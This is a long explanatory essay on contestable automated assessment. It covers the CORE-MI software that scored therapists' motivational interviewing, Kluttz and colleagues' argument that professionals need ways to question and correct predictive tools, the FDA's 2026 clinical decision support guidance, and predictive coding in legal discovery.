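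Hirsch and colleagues recommended phased deployment to improve accuracy, legible measures that users can trace to the transcript, training for therapists and supervisors, and monitoring for misuse and bias. Kluttz and colleagues later reworked these four strategies for other professions.

Phased deployment means introducing the software in stages and fixing errors before much depends on its scores. Something similar happened at the counselling centre, where researchers had human coders rate 96 sessions in mid-2018 and used some of the results to adapt the models. They had another 92 rated in late 2019 and found the labelling about as accurate as before, with overall F1 scores of 0.52 and 0.51. Better accuracy means fewer wrong scores to challenge, but it doesn't help a therapist who still receives one.

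Therapists could have a real chance to challenge the системе during an early trial if developers asked the first users what was wrong and changed the system in response, but they might lose that influence once the trial ended. At the counselling centre, the corrections came from trained coders. The developers also planned to send sessions that the software scored with low confidence to human annotators, and to retrain it on their work. This would avoid the incentive problem, because independent coders have no stake in a therapist's score, but it would also leave therapists without a say.

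Traceable measures make a score easier to challenge. In the invented example, the therapist can find the mislabelled reflections only because the ratio comes from labels that she can inspect. But the table of measures above shows that traceability was uneven in practice. The software confused simple and complex reflections, so the developers merged them in the on-screen labels, yet they kept the percentage of complex reflections as one of the six measures. A therapist could lose points on that measure without being able to see which reflections had lowered her score.

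Empathy and spirit ratings are even harder to trace, partly because of the coding manuals. Houck and colleagues want these ratings to reflect an overall impression that may not break down into separate elements. A human rater might be unable to list the utterances behind an empathy rating of 3, but the therapist could ask her about it. With the software, the therapist has the transcript but can't tell which parts affected the rating. Up to four of the 12 points depend on such ratings.

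Whether training helps people challenge scores depends on what it covers. Therapists who learn how often the software mislabels reflections will know where to look for errors. If they learn only how to read the charts, they may accept the results more readily. Training for supervisors probably matters more, because a supervisor usually hears the complaint and decides what to do about the score. A supervisor who knows that the software has trouble with non-adherent behaviour might play the recording before criticising the therapist. In 2021, Flemotomos and colleagues still considered training essential, and wrote that being open to such technology should not mean accepting its results uncritically.

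Monitoring deals with problems that individuals can't easily see. A clinic might start using practice scores to decide whom to dismiss, or the software might consistently give lower scores to therapists who treat a certain group of clients. CORE-MI, for example, was more likely to confuse two speakers with similar voices, so it would have failed more often for some therapists than others depending on whom they treated, a pattern that someone comparing thousands of sessions could notice.

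But monitoring gives the power to act to whoever does the monitoring. If the clinic's managers do it, they may be slow to find that they have misused the scores themselves. Therapists' objections would help a monitor, since a cluster of complaints about the same measure suggests a fault in the model. But therapists would have a real chance of changing something only if the clinic also gave someone the job of answering their objections.

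### Evidence and commercial interests

The five-page *Designing Contestability* offered its recommendations tentatively, as lessons from a design in progress. Hirsch and colleagues did not test whether therapists would contest scores given the chance, whether their objections would be right, or whether supervisors would respond. A study of these questions could have compared reports with and without a way to dispute labels, and had independent coders check the disputed utterances. The 2021 evaluation covered more than 5,000 recordings, but it measured how well the software agreed with human coders and gave no figures on disputes.

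Four of the 2017 paper's five authors also came to have a financial interest in the subject. In the 2021 evaluation, Hirsch, Imel, Atkins and Narayanan declared that they were co-founders and part owners of Lyssn.io, a company that makes tools for training, supervision and quality assurance in psychotherapy. The declaration does not mention the fifth, Merced, who was not an author of the evaluation. Such a company benefits if therapists accept automated scoring, and they may accept it more readily if they are promised that they can contest the results.

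This is a weak reason to doubt that therapists need a way to object, because a seller of scoring software could save itself trouble by leaving one out. It is a better reason to want independent tests of the software's accuracy, since the developers produced the published figures. It also bears on whether clinics should score their therapists automatically at all, a question that comes before any of the four strategies.

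## How did therapists react to being scored by software?

*It's hard to argue with a computer* (2018) reported the user evaluation of CORE-MI that Hirsch and colleagues had promised a year earlier. The 21 counsellors and trainees they interviewed liked the software. The experienced ones seemed inclined to question a score that didn't match their own impression of a session, while the novices seemed willing to accept it because they thought the software was objective. This is awkward for contestability because participants thought the software was particularly useful for training, where most of the people it scored would be novices.

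### A mock session and its report

Hirsch and colleagues recruited ten novices and 11 experienced counsellors. Each held a mock motivational interviewing session while CORE-MI recorded it, then saw the report and talked to an interviewer about the scores and using such reports at work. A companion paper in the journal *Psychotherapy*, *Design feasibility of an automated, machine-learning based feedback system for motivational interviewing* (2019), gives ratings from the same number of novice and experienced therapists, almost certainly the same people. Their sessions lasted ten minutes, and the client was a standardised patient, usually an actor who plays the same case for everyone.

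The mock sessions were a reasonable first test of whether the software worked and whether people could use its reports, but a poor test of whether they would dispute a score. A bad result has no consequences for a counsellor at work, so she has little reason to challenge it. She also knows nothing about an invented client beyond what is in the recording.

Ten minutes is also a small sample. Suppose a counsellor offers five reflections and asks five questions. Her ratio of reflections to questions is 1, which just meets the coding manual's threshold for fair practice. If the software misclassifies one reflection as a question, the ratio drops to 4/6, or about 0.67, and she falls short. A participant who dismissed an odd score from such a short session may have been sensible to do so.

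### What they liked and what they feared

All the therapists found the system easy to use and were satisfied with their feedback, and 90% said they were likely to use it in their practice. In the interviews, everyone thought CORE-MI could help with feedback and supervision, particularly by giving trainees and supervisors something to talk about. The reports also led eighteen therapists to reflect on their technique, nine on how well they had done and seven on what they could improve.

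Some of this enthusiasm may have been politeness, since the research team had built the software and included three of Lyssn's founders. Some interviewees also struggled to work out what the measures meant. A counsellor who isn't sure what "spirit" measures can find the software easy to use and still be unable to say what is wrong with her score.

When Hirsch and colleagues explored how participants felt about surveillance and misuse at work, four of the 21 worried that workplaces could misuse the tool. This count may understate the concern, because the question was hypothetical for people who had just been talking to an actor. Participants could also fear misuse and still be enthusiastic about the tool, since a manager could use the same report to supervise a therapist or to dismiss one.

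### Disputing, deferring and doubting

Hirsch said in Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018) that therapists trusted the model highly, probably because advances in AI had received so much news coverage and the public generally viewed the technology favourably. One therapist said, "It's hard to argue with a computer," which gave the 2018 paper its title. Hirsch warned that the system could be wrong and encouraged therapists to speak up when they disagreed with it.

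The same article put the software's accuracy at about 90% "compared to a human expert". It doesn't explain the figure, which may mean that the software agreed with human raters about 90% as well as they agreed with one another. Exact agreement with human raters on empathy was much lower in the later evaluation. A therapist who hears that the software is 90% accurate is likely to look for the fault in herself before she doubts the score.

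In the feasibility study, 83% of the therapists found the feedback consistent with their own view of their performance. (No whole number of people out of 21 comes to 83%, so some presumably skipped the question, or the figure is an average.) Most therefore had nothing to dispute, which makes the three or four whose feedback did not fit the more interesting cases. Some of the agreement may also have been deference, because participants judged the match only after seeing their scores, and by then a novice might have revised her opinion of the session to agree with the report.

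Whether she would be wrong to do so depends on whether the score or her own judgment was more accurate. Beginners may well misjudge their own skill, and a novice who lowers an inflated opinion of herself because of an accurate score has learned something. To distinguish learning from misplaced deference, the researchers would have needed independent human ratings of the same mock sessions. They could then have compared how people responded to correct and incorrect scores.

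An invented example shows why both kinds of response matter. Suppose 20 scores in every 100 are wrong, and therapists dispute 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. They will raise 16 objections, eight of them justified, and leave 12 wrong scores unchallenged. If novices dispute only 10% of the wrong scores, they will leave 18 unchallenged. A clinic that counted complaints would see fewer from the novices and might conclude that the software worked better for them.

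The 2018 study therefore weakens the assumption that people will object if software gives them the means. Some experienced counsellors questioned their scores without a feature to prompt them, because they had a firm judgement of their own to compare with the score. A dispute button would give them a way to record their objections, but it would be less useful to a novice who doesn't suspect an error. The difference between experienced counsellors and novices comes from interviews with only 21 people, however, and Hirsch and colleagues described it only as a tendency.

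### When the scores counted

A more recent study, Maschke's *Discretion in Fidelity Practice* (2026), looked at workers at a non-profit that needed the scores for federal funding. The Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018 tied federal payments for American child-welfare services to the use of evidence-based methods and to proof of fidelity, meaning that staff carry out the methods as intended. The non-profit, in a small rural state, used an AI tool to record motivational interviewing sessions with clients and report how well the worker had followed the method. Maschke observed the organisation for more than 120 hours and interviewed 25 frontline workers and 15 leaders.

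Some workers saw the tool as a chance to improve their skills, but in Maschke's preliminary analysis most experienced it as psychologically unsafe for themselves and their clients. They responded by choosing which sessions to record. Some recorded "chatty" clients, who they believed would give the software enough material for an accurate evaluation. Others waited for a session with light content, to keep a client's painful experiences off the recording and protect the relationship. Still others recorded whichever client they were seeing when a deadline approached.

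Suchman had seen similar resistance when office workers ignored parts of The Coordinator. Such resistance can spare a worker a bad score and a client an intrusive recording. But if workers stop recording quiet clients, nobody will find out whether the software misjudges those sessions, and the agency will collect reports on its easiest conversations. The workers also had no clear idea what a low score would lead to, because their leaders did not know what data the federal government would require. Without knowing the consequences, a worker can hardly judge whether objecting is worth the trouble.

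The four counsellors who worried about misuse in 2018 therefore look more representative than their number suggested. The two studies can't be compared directly, because the child-welfare workers had real clients, a different tool and a legal mandate to satisfy. But enthusiasm after a ten-minute trial was evidently a poor predictor of how people would feel once an employer depended on the recordings.

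### Trust, evidence and second opinions

Therapists may use such a tool without trusting it. Kleine and colleagues showed 206 psychology students and trainee therapists slides about a feedback tool modelled on CORE-MI and asked whether they would use it in their future work. Participants were more willing if they believed the tool was useful or that people important to them would think they should use it. Their trust in the tool was unrelated to their willingness to use it. Nobody had tried the tool, so the survey measured intentions, not behaviour. Still, a manager who sees that every therapist has logged in should not infer that they all believe their scores.

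Beginners do not always defer to the software either. In *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training*, Converse, Louie and colleagues (2026) followed first-year doctoral students who practised on one another and could upload the recordings for AI feedback. Nine students compared this feedback with their classmates' and rated their classmates as more constructive, more helpful and better at recognising what needed improvement. They complained of the AI's transcription errors and narrow focus on empathy, but liked the alternative wordings it offered.

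Unlike the novices of 2018, these students had another person's opinion of the same session. That could explain why they found fault more readily, though nine volunteers are too few to confirm it, and privacy concerns had put off some of their classmates. If the explanation is right, another person's opinion may help a novice more than a form for disputing scores, because it gives her a reason to suspect an error.

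Hirsch and colleagues had recommended traceable measures partly so that people could challenge them, but seeing the evidence for a score may also make people readier to believe it. In *Preservice Special Education Teachers’ Acceptance of an AI-Based Microteaching Evaluation*, a 2026 study of trainee teachers, all 20 interviewees said they found the AI's evaluation persuasive because it tied scores to quotations and time-stamped moments from their own lessons. One student came to accept judgements that she had at first found hard to accept. All 20 also said that discrepancies between scores had prompted them to question and reflect. Being persuaded by the evidence is welcome when the score is right, but a list of real quotations with the wrong labels could still look convincing.

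The belief that machines are objective has also lasted. In *Generative AI in simulation debriefings*, a 2026 study of medical training, one participant said, "A human can't be completely objective; AI is objective." Another complained of not knowing how the system worked. Researchers sometimes encourage the belief in objectivity. *Protocol for a randomized controlled trial*, the plan for a study of exercise before therapy for depression, describes Lyssn's empathy and collaboration scores as "objective assessments" of each session. The scores are objective in the sense that participants don't fill them in, but the models that produce them learned from human judgements.

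### Automated scoring in 2025 and 2026

Lyssn has taken this kind of software furthest from the laboratory. Magill, Mastroleo and Martino (2022), in *Technology-Based Methods for Training Counseling Skills in Behavioral Health*, describe a service that charges a monthly fee per provider and covers general counselling skills, motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs* examines its uptake and reports on focus groups in a large opioid treatment programme. *Harnessing Innovative Technologies to Train Nurses in Suicide Safety Planning* describes another version, used in a suicide prevention course for hospital nurses. Each nurse practised with an actor and then reviewed her scores privately, with a transcript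 available. The review could take as little as five minutes, which is hardly enough time to check two scores.

Most clinics are probably still far from scoring therapists with software. Marriott, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Fidelity Monitoring Practices in Community Behavioral Health Care*, found that session recordings were among the least common ways of checking fidelity, and software can't score an unrecorded session. Shafran, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *From innovation to implementation*, also treated AI feedback on therapists' fidelity mainly as a future possibility, writing that AI "could revolutionize" training and supervision.

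Accuracy varies with the material and with what counts as a correct answer. In *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing*, Dutch researchers trained a model on 253 typed conversations from a suicide-prevention helpline. It chose the right category for 72% of the counsellors' messages, with a kappa of 0.69 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Typed chats avoid the transcription errors and speaker mix-ups that affected CORE-MI. The model also distinguished fairly well between messages that fit motivational interviewing and those that did not, with a kappa of 0.65. But the second group included closed questions and filler remarks as well as confrontation, so the figure doesn't show how well the model detects confrontation, which a therapist would most resent being accused of.

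Newer systems can skip the hand-coded training sessions. Cecil, Kokje and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of AI-enabled virtual patient simulation on training outcomes and insecurities*, tested a platform on which students and trainees interviewed simulated patients. A large language model received descriptions of five interviewing techniques and scored each participant from 1 to 10 on each technique. One licensed psychotherapist, whose ratings never differed from the software's by more than a point, checked four sessions. The 44 people in that arm of the trial completed 176 sessions, four each. Four sessions are too few to reveal rare errors, and close agreement means little if most scores fall in a narrow band. Current language models may well score sessions better than CORE-MI did, but they make it much easier to give trainees a scoring system without testing it as thoroughly as CORE-MI's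 developers tested theirs.

The largest planned test of Lyssn's software in ordinary clinics is a trial led by the University of Pennsylvania, with the company as a collaborator. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health*, the trial's protocol, gives a target of 50 therapists and 1,875 clients, but a later registry entry lists a total enrolment of 425. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which clinics begin with their usual supervision and switch to the software at different times in random order. Before the trial, the developers held focus groups with likely users, 18 community therapists and 12 clinical leaders, about whether such a tool would be feasible, as reported in *Knowledge and attitudes toward an artificial intelligence-based fidelity measurement* (Creed, Kuo and colleagues, 2022).

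The University of Pennsylvania's registry entry, *AI-Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT*, lists transcripts, annotation tools and AI-generated metrics among the features for therapists and supervisors. Therapists could use annotations to record objections, as notes let them do in CORE-MI. But neither the entry nor the published descriptions of the nurses' version, the doctoral students' tool and the patient simulator mention a way to dispute a score, correct it or require a supervisor to respond. These are research documents, not user manuals, so they may leave out such a feature, and a supervisor can always disregard a score on her own authority.

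The trial could still reveal something about how therapists treat their scores. *AI Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT*, another copy of the registration, says that in the pilot phase the software logs which features people use and how long they spend on sessions, transcripts and AI feedback. Those logs could show whether therapists look at the evidence or only at the numbers, but not whether a therapist who read the transcript thought the score was wrong. One of the trial's main outcomes is the change in therapists' CBT scores, which the software itself awards. If it consistently misjudges a therapist's work, the trial's results will count that error as part of her skill.

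## Why were explanations thought too little for professionals?

CORE-MI scored therapists on their own work, but doctors and lawyers more often use software for advice about someone else. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz and colleagues extended contestability to these professions. They argued that professionals may defer to software even when it provides explanations, and that they need ways to question and correct it while they work.

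All three worked at the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley. They posted the text in January 2019 on SSRN, an online library of working papers, as number 3311894. Some researchers cited it that year as "Contestability and Professionals", which can make it look like a separate paper. In the July 2019 version, Kluttz and colleagues used clinical decision support as their case. In the chapter that Cambridge University Press published in August 2020, they named lawyers' predictive coding software instead, but their most detailed example was still medical.

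### Why predictive tools are hard to question

Kluttz and colleagues find three difficulties with predictive tools: the rules come from data, the tools can be opaque, and a model's behaviour can differ between cases and change over time. Because the rules come from data, experts can pass their knowledge to the model only through examples, and other experts can receive it only through the model's predictions. Kluttz and colleagues consider both transfers a problem.

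Opacity depends on the kind of model. A doctor can follow a shallow decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) or a logistic regression (a weighted sum of facts), but not a neural network or an ensemble that combines the results of many models.

Because the tool's behaviour changes, a family history might count heavily for one woman and hardly at all for another, and the same woman might get a different result next year. A doctor who has worked out how the tool behaves may therefore be relying on outdated knowledge.

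### What transparency laws reveal

Transparency was the usual remedy for such problems, but the word covers several things. Kluttz and colleagues use American laws to separate three of them:

- **A system's existence and scope.** The Privacy Act's public notices belong here, and the E-Government Act of 2002 also requires agencies to assess how new technology will affect privacy.
- **Its decision rules.** The Freedom of Information Act lets people request documents that show how a government process works.
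- **Its outputs.** Credit laws that let people see their data or the reasons for a rejection belong here.

A doctor might know that her hospital used a risk model, how it worked in general and why it had flagged a particular patient, but not how its developers had chosen the data. According to Kluttz and colleagues, computer scientists tend to use "transparency" to mean openness about a model's internals or outputs. Social scientists and statisticians also expect to learn how researchers gathered and cleaned the data and chose the thresholds. This broader meaning is more useful to a critic, because the people who made those choices could have made them differently.

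By 2019 researchers and regulators were turning from transparency to explanation. They increasingly recognised that people could not understand some algorithms even with full access to the code and data.

### Explaining a breast-cancer risk score

Kluttz and colleagues judge what explanations can do by drawing on Tim Miller's review of more than 200 social science articles, which found that people's explanations are causal, contrastive, selective and social. They apply these four features to software that classifies a patient's risk of breast cancer as low, medium or high.

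It gives no figures, so suppose that a very simple model awards points to each category and picks the one with the highest total. One patient's record produces these points:

| Recorded fact | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 62 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Mother had breast cancer | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| One earlier biopsy, harmless | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **6** | **7** |

A causal explanation gives the reasons the model classified the patient as high risk. In this case, her age and her mother's illness each added three points. These reasons don't explain what might give her cancer, because the model has learned only correlations. Kluttz and colleagues accept that software can give such explanations but doubt that they add much to a doctor's understanding.

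A contrastive explanation answers "Why high and not medium?" For that, the doctor compares the two columns:

7 − 6 = (3 − 3) + (3 − 1) + (1 − 2) = 0 + 2 − 1 = 1.

Age adds the same amount to both categories, so the mother's illness determines which one the classifier chooses. Kluttz and colleagues prefer this kind of explanation for classifiers, which learn to choose among a fixed set of alternatives.

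People explain selectively, giving a few key reasons and leaving out the rest. The chapter describes a hypothetical model with 500 features, too many to list, where the relevant ones may differ between patients and change over time. The designer has to decide which features the explanation shows. If the screen lists the top five and the mistake is in the sixth, the doctor won't see it.

Explanations are also a social act, in which one person passes knowledge to another. A doctor who explains a diagnosis wants the patient to understand her own risk. Software has trouble explaining risk when features interact. For example, the effect of a mother's illness might depend on the patient's age and dozens of other facts, in which case no single number of points would describe it.

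Kluttz and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that professionals need something stronger than transparency and explainability. They add that the human may also have to give knowledge to the machine. Suppose the doctor knows that the woman recorded as the patient's mother is her adoptive mother. Without that row, the totals become 2, 5 and 4, and the patient moves to medium risk. The explanation shows the doctor which fact to check, but she has to supply the knowledge of the adoption herself.

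Their argument is most convincing in cases like this one, where the professional has information the model lacks. It is weaker when she only finds the model hard to understand, because she will then have trouble contesting it too.

### Questioning inside and outside the system

The chapter's central claim is that professionals should be able to challenge a result within the system that produced it. If the system only explains its results, the doctor who disagrees has to take her objection elsewhere. Kluttz and colleagues call such steps "out-of-band activities" and give exception handling and appeals as examples. In a contestable system, she could correct the family history on the same screen and see the new result. The system would also use feedback from professionals to improve later predictions, so they would help shape the model as part of their ordinary work.

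The doctor can correct the record before anyone acts on it, whereas a lawsuit comes after the harm and deals with one case at great expense.

Kluttz and colleagues add an argument about blame. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), pilots had relied on a badly designed chart that showed the terrain and its elevation at different scales. The lower court found that the pilots were not negligent, but a federal appeals court rejected the idea that they could rely on the graphics and disregard the printed words and figures, and it divided the fault. If courts expect professionals to be critical of their tools, it is reasonable to ask for tools that they can examine and question.

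But putting questions inside the system also creates problems. Correcting one patient's family history affects only her. If the doctor objects that a harmless biopsy should not count as evidence against high risk, accepting the objection would change other patients' results, and another doctor might disagree. Kluttz and colleagues describe professionals as a potential source of governance for these systems, but they set out no procedure for resolving disagreements between them. A model that keeps learning from its users will also keep changing, which worsens one of the three difficulties described in the chapter.

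Procedures outside the software therefore remain useful, especially for patients like the woman classified as high risk, who never sees the doctor's screen. Kluttz and colleagues would ideally like contestability to support engagement with decision subjects and the public, but they write mainly about professionals. *Beyond Explanation*, which builds on their work, proposes rights to evidence for individuals who contest decisions. It also takes up earlier scholars' warning that formal mechanisms can turn into rituals. That could happen inside software too, if doctors could enter corrections but nobody acted on them.

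### What changed from the 2017 strategies

The chapter attributes the idea of contestability as a design objective to Hirsch and colleagues and condenses their four strategies into three principles: phased introduction, legibility and monitoring for harm. It includes letting users ask questions and record disagreements under monitoring.

This list omits training for users and supervisors. Kluttz and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that contestable design can itself help train people, because they learn through use. But users learn this way only if they question the tool. The novices who tried CORE-MI seemed inclined to accept its scores, so they may have needed separate training most.

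The conflict between the person being scored and her employer also gets less attention. A footnote mentions that managers could use the psychotherapy software as a "blunt assessment tool", but the main argument concerns experts who judge other people's cases. A doctor usually gains nothing from moving a patient from high to medium risk, so developers have less reason to suspect her corrections than a counsellor's corrections to her own score. This makes it easier to justify letting professionals shape a model, but the argument doesn't automatically apply to the counsellor, who has a personal stake in the result.

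### Four directions for design

Kluttz and colleagues point to existing tools and research that could form part of a contestable system. One is Google's What-If Tool, which lets people change the data and see how a model's results change, compare two models on the same data, and test constraints meant to make results fairer. In the breast-cancer example, a doctor could remove the mother's illness from the data and see the classification drop to medium.

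Another tool, LIME, explains a single prediction by building a simpler model of how the original behaves in similar cases. A companion method, SP-LIME, selects representative cases to show how the model behaves as a whole. Kluttz and colleagues acknowledge that these tools only provide information, and would put them in an interactive interface where professionals could explore predictions.

Experts can also contribute during training, through interactive machine learning. In other research the chapter cites, experts work with a finished model in real time. Experts involved early have more influence over what the model learns, but they may discover its worst mistakes only when they use it on real cases.

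Finally, professionals could set the thresholds themselves, and the software would keep the settings visible. A default threshold can hide a judgement about harm. Horvitz's formula for the threshold in his calendar assistant, c / (b + c), applies here if b is the benefit of an extra scan to a woman who has cancer and c is the harm of one to a woman who does not. If doctors think the benefit is 19 times the harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. A hospital with long queues, where a needless scan delays somebody else's, might put the ratio at nine to one, which raises the threshold to 10%. These choices are medical and ethical, so there is a good case for leaving them to the hospital rather than a software company. It is less clear whether each doctor should choose her own threshold, since two patients with the same risk could then receive different care.

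### The American rule on clinical software

Kluttz and colleagues found some support for their view in American medical law. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which spares its makers the approval process for devices. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
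2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let her "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

Kluttz and colleagues read this as evidence that Congress prefers human expert reasoning, and argue that contestable systems would suit such a rule well. How well they fit depends on what a developer must provide to meet the fourth criterion.

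The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. A presentation by the agency's staff, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), summarises the recommendations. Developers should state the software's purpose and the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown. The agency also considers whether a decision is urgent, because a hurried doctor has too little time to review the advice and is more prone to automation bias.

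The full text, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), includes two examples close to the one in the chapter. In the first, software uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and status for BRCA1 (a gene linked to breast cancer) to recommend that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms or an additional ultrasound. This software can avoid regulation as a device if it also meets the fourth criterion.

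The second example fails that criterion. The software suggests follow-up options after an annual mammogram, and its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But they don't adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record. They also leave out details of the data, such as breast density and ethnicity, that a doctor would need to judge whether the results apply to her patients. And she can't find out which variables most influenced the recommendation.

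For the fourth criterion, the FDA asks for information but not for a way to correct the software, record a disagreement or change a threshold. Software could qualify even if a doctor could only read the basis for its recommendation. The rule protects her independent judgement, as Kluttz and colleagues wanted, but through the kind of explanation they considered too little.

The 2026 guidance may also have lowered the standard for those explanations. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) conclude in their law-firm commentary, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, that the FDA now seems to expect less detailed disclosure than it did in 2022. The agency advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant facts first. This is sensible for a model with 500 features, but it gives the developer more control over what a doctor sees.

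The FDA has also relaxed its approach to risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger explain that under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against some software of this kind, where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety. When the agency does not review software, patients depend more on doctors to notice its errors.

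### Would better explanations be enough?

Kluttz and colleagues report no experiment of their own. They call contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques", and expect the right information and interactions to vary between professions and settings. They argue against relying on explanations, citing a 2015 paper on clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues. That paper describes earlier studies in which explanations sometimes led to better decisions and sometimes to worse ones. These mixed results are a reason not to base policy on explanations alone, but they don't show that contestable tools would do better.

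Some of the studies they cite in favour of contestable systems are about presenting information well. In one, drivers of an electric car felt less anxious when the display showed the uncertainty in the car's remaining range rather than just a single figure. Other research found that showing the uncertainty in weather forecasts could improve people's decisions and their trust in the forecasts. Neither result depends on people being able to correct the estimate.

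A direct test would also have to count the harm that corrections do. Suppose a tool is right in a share a of cases. Doctors who can overrule it fix a share f of its errors but spoil a share s of its correct results. Accuracy improves only if f(1 − a) is greater than sa, which means

s < f(1 − a) / a.

If the tool is right 90% of the time and doctors fix 60% of its errors, overall accuracy falls once they wrongly change more than 6.7% of its correct results. If the tool is right 98% of the time, the limit drops to about 1.2%, so doctors have to be more selective about which results they change. Kluttz and colleagues also value contestability because it keeps professionals engaged and responsible, so they might accept some loss of accuracy, but they don't discuss how much.

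An experiment could compare a fixed explanation, an interactive one, and an interactive one that also lets users make corrections. The second condition matters because a defender of explainability could argue that good interactive explanations already do what Kluttz and colleagues call for in their chapter. Kluttz and colleagues observe that most research and policy treated explanations as static, and cite a 2018 review that recommended interactive ones. They also cite work on systems that let users ask what would happen with different data, why the system needs a particular piece of information, and why it did not give a different result. A doctor who asks such questions is already questioning the software while using it, without having to file an appeal.

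For a single patient, this reply is largely right. The doctor makes the final decision, so she can disregard the classification once she has found the mistake in the family history.

The reply is less convincing when the same error will recur. If the model misjudges harmless biopsies, a doctor with excellent explanations must still notice and overrule the error for every affected patient, and a less attentive colleague may miss it. Leofante and colleagues therefore argue that a contestable system should both explain its decisions interactively and revise its decision-making when a challenge succeeds. Interactive explanation is also much less useful to someone without the authority to overrule the result, such as a counsellor whose supervisor has already accepted her score.

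## Did lawyers question the software that sorted their documents?

Lawyers who use predictive coding already have much of what Kluttz and colleagues wanted for professionals. They train the software on their own examples, can see its prediction for every document, and can overrule it. Mulligan took part in two studies of how the legal profession used these tools. The second, from 2021, found that lawyers had little interest in understanding the software or learning how much it missed.

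### How predictive coding works

In the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can ask the other for documents that bear on the dispute, so that both have the facts they need to argue their case. The side that receives a request searches its own files for them, holds back privileged ones, such as confidential letters to its lawyers, and hands over the rest. Its opponent can't repeat the search and has to trust that it was done properly.

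Email has made these searches enormous. Endo (2018), in *Technological Opacity & Procedural Injustice*, estimates that the email of just three supervisors can exceed 100,000 documents in a year. Lawyers used to read everything or search for keywords. With predictive coding, they show the software what a relevant document looks like, typically in these steps:

1. Someone chooses a first set of documents, at random or deliberately.
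2. A lawyer who knows the case labels each of them as relevant or not.
3. The software builds a model from the labels and scores the remaining documents by how likely they are to be relevant.
4. The lawyer checks some of the results, and the software revises its model.
5. Before anything goes to the other side, people review the selected documents or test the results on a sample.

According to Delgado's *Sociotechnical Design in Legal Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a handful of litigators first tried such methods in 2008, in experiments that the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted. Lawyers first used them in a live case in 2012. Judge Andrew Peck approved predictive coding that year, and by 2015 an influential group of judges was recommending it for large cases.

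### Where to put the cut-off

The software produces a ranking, and someone has to decide how far down the list to go. In an invented example, a company has 100,000 documents, of which 5,000 are relevant to a lawsuit. Its lawyers consider two cut-offs:

| | Stricter cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Documents returned | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Relevant documents among them | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Recall (share of all relevant documents found) | 4,000 / 5,000 = 80% | 4,500 / 5,000 = 90% |
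| Precision (share of returned documents that are relevant) | 4,000 / 6,000 ≈ 67% | 4,500 / 10,000 = 45% |
| Relevant documents missed | 1,000 | 500 |

The looser cut-off adds 4,000 documents, of which only 500 are relevant. If review costs $2 a document, the company pays another $8,000, or $16 for each additional relevant document.

Lawyers can't use statistics to settle whether the extra $8,000 is worth paying. Since 2015 the federal rules have defined the scope of discovery partly by whether it is "proportional to the needs of the case". The sum might be trivial in a lawsuit over a dangerous drug and excessive in one over an unpaid invoice for $20,000. Whether it is worth paying also depends on what the 500 documents contain. They may repeat what the first 4,000 show, or include the one email in which a manager explains why he refused somebody a promotion. The software estimates whether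 a document is relevant, not how much it would help to prove a claim.

The company has reason to prefer the stricter cut-off, because it pays for the review and may be happy for damaging emails to go unfound. The person suing loses any evidence the search misses, although she may not want to read 5,500 irrelevant documents either. Someone has to weigh these interests under the law, and if the cut-off is simply left at the software's default, nobody will have weighed them for this case.

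Sampling for missed documents takes judgement too. The stricter cut-off rejects 94,000 documents, of which 1,000, or about 1.1%, are relevant. A lawyer could truthfully report that only about 1% of the rejected documents were relevant, although the search had missed a fifth of all the relevant documents. Small samples are also imprecise. If she reads 1,000 rejected documents and finds eight relevant ones, the usual margin of error puts recall between the low seventies and the low nineties, in percent. That range includes the recall at both cut-offs in the table.

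### The people who sold, bought and used it

Mulligan and Kluttz (2019) presented *AI, Professionals, and Professional Work* in April at We Robot, a conference on law and robotics. Kluttz and Mulligan published the study later that year in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* as *Automated Decision Support Technologies and the Legal Profession*. They interviewed representatives of the companies that developed and sold the software, and legal professionals who decided whether and how to use it. They studied how software companies were changing relations between lawyers and clients, how lawyers understood their duties as a result, and how the systems produced and displayed knowledge. They found that pressure to cut costs was driving adoption.

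They recommend that regulation and professional rules should bring lawyers and software into "deeper conversation", which is close to the book chapter's argument. The recommendation assumes that lawyers would have that conversation if the software allowed it.

The follow-up paper, *Who needs imagination?* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2021), casts doubt on that assumption. It draws on 20 interviews with American legal professionals who designed, used or bought these systems, and on 15 hours of training videos. It refers readers to the 2019 article for its methods, so the two publications probably share interviews and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

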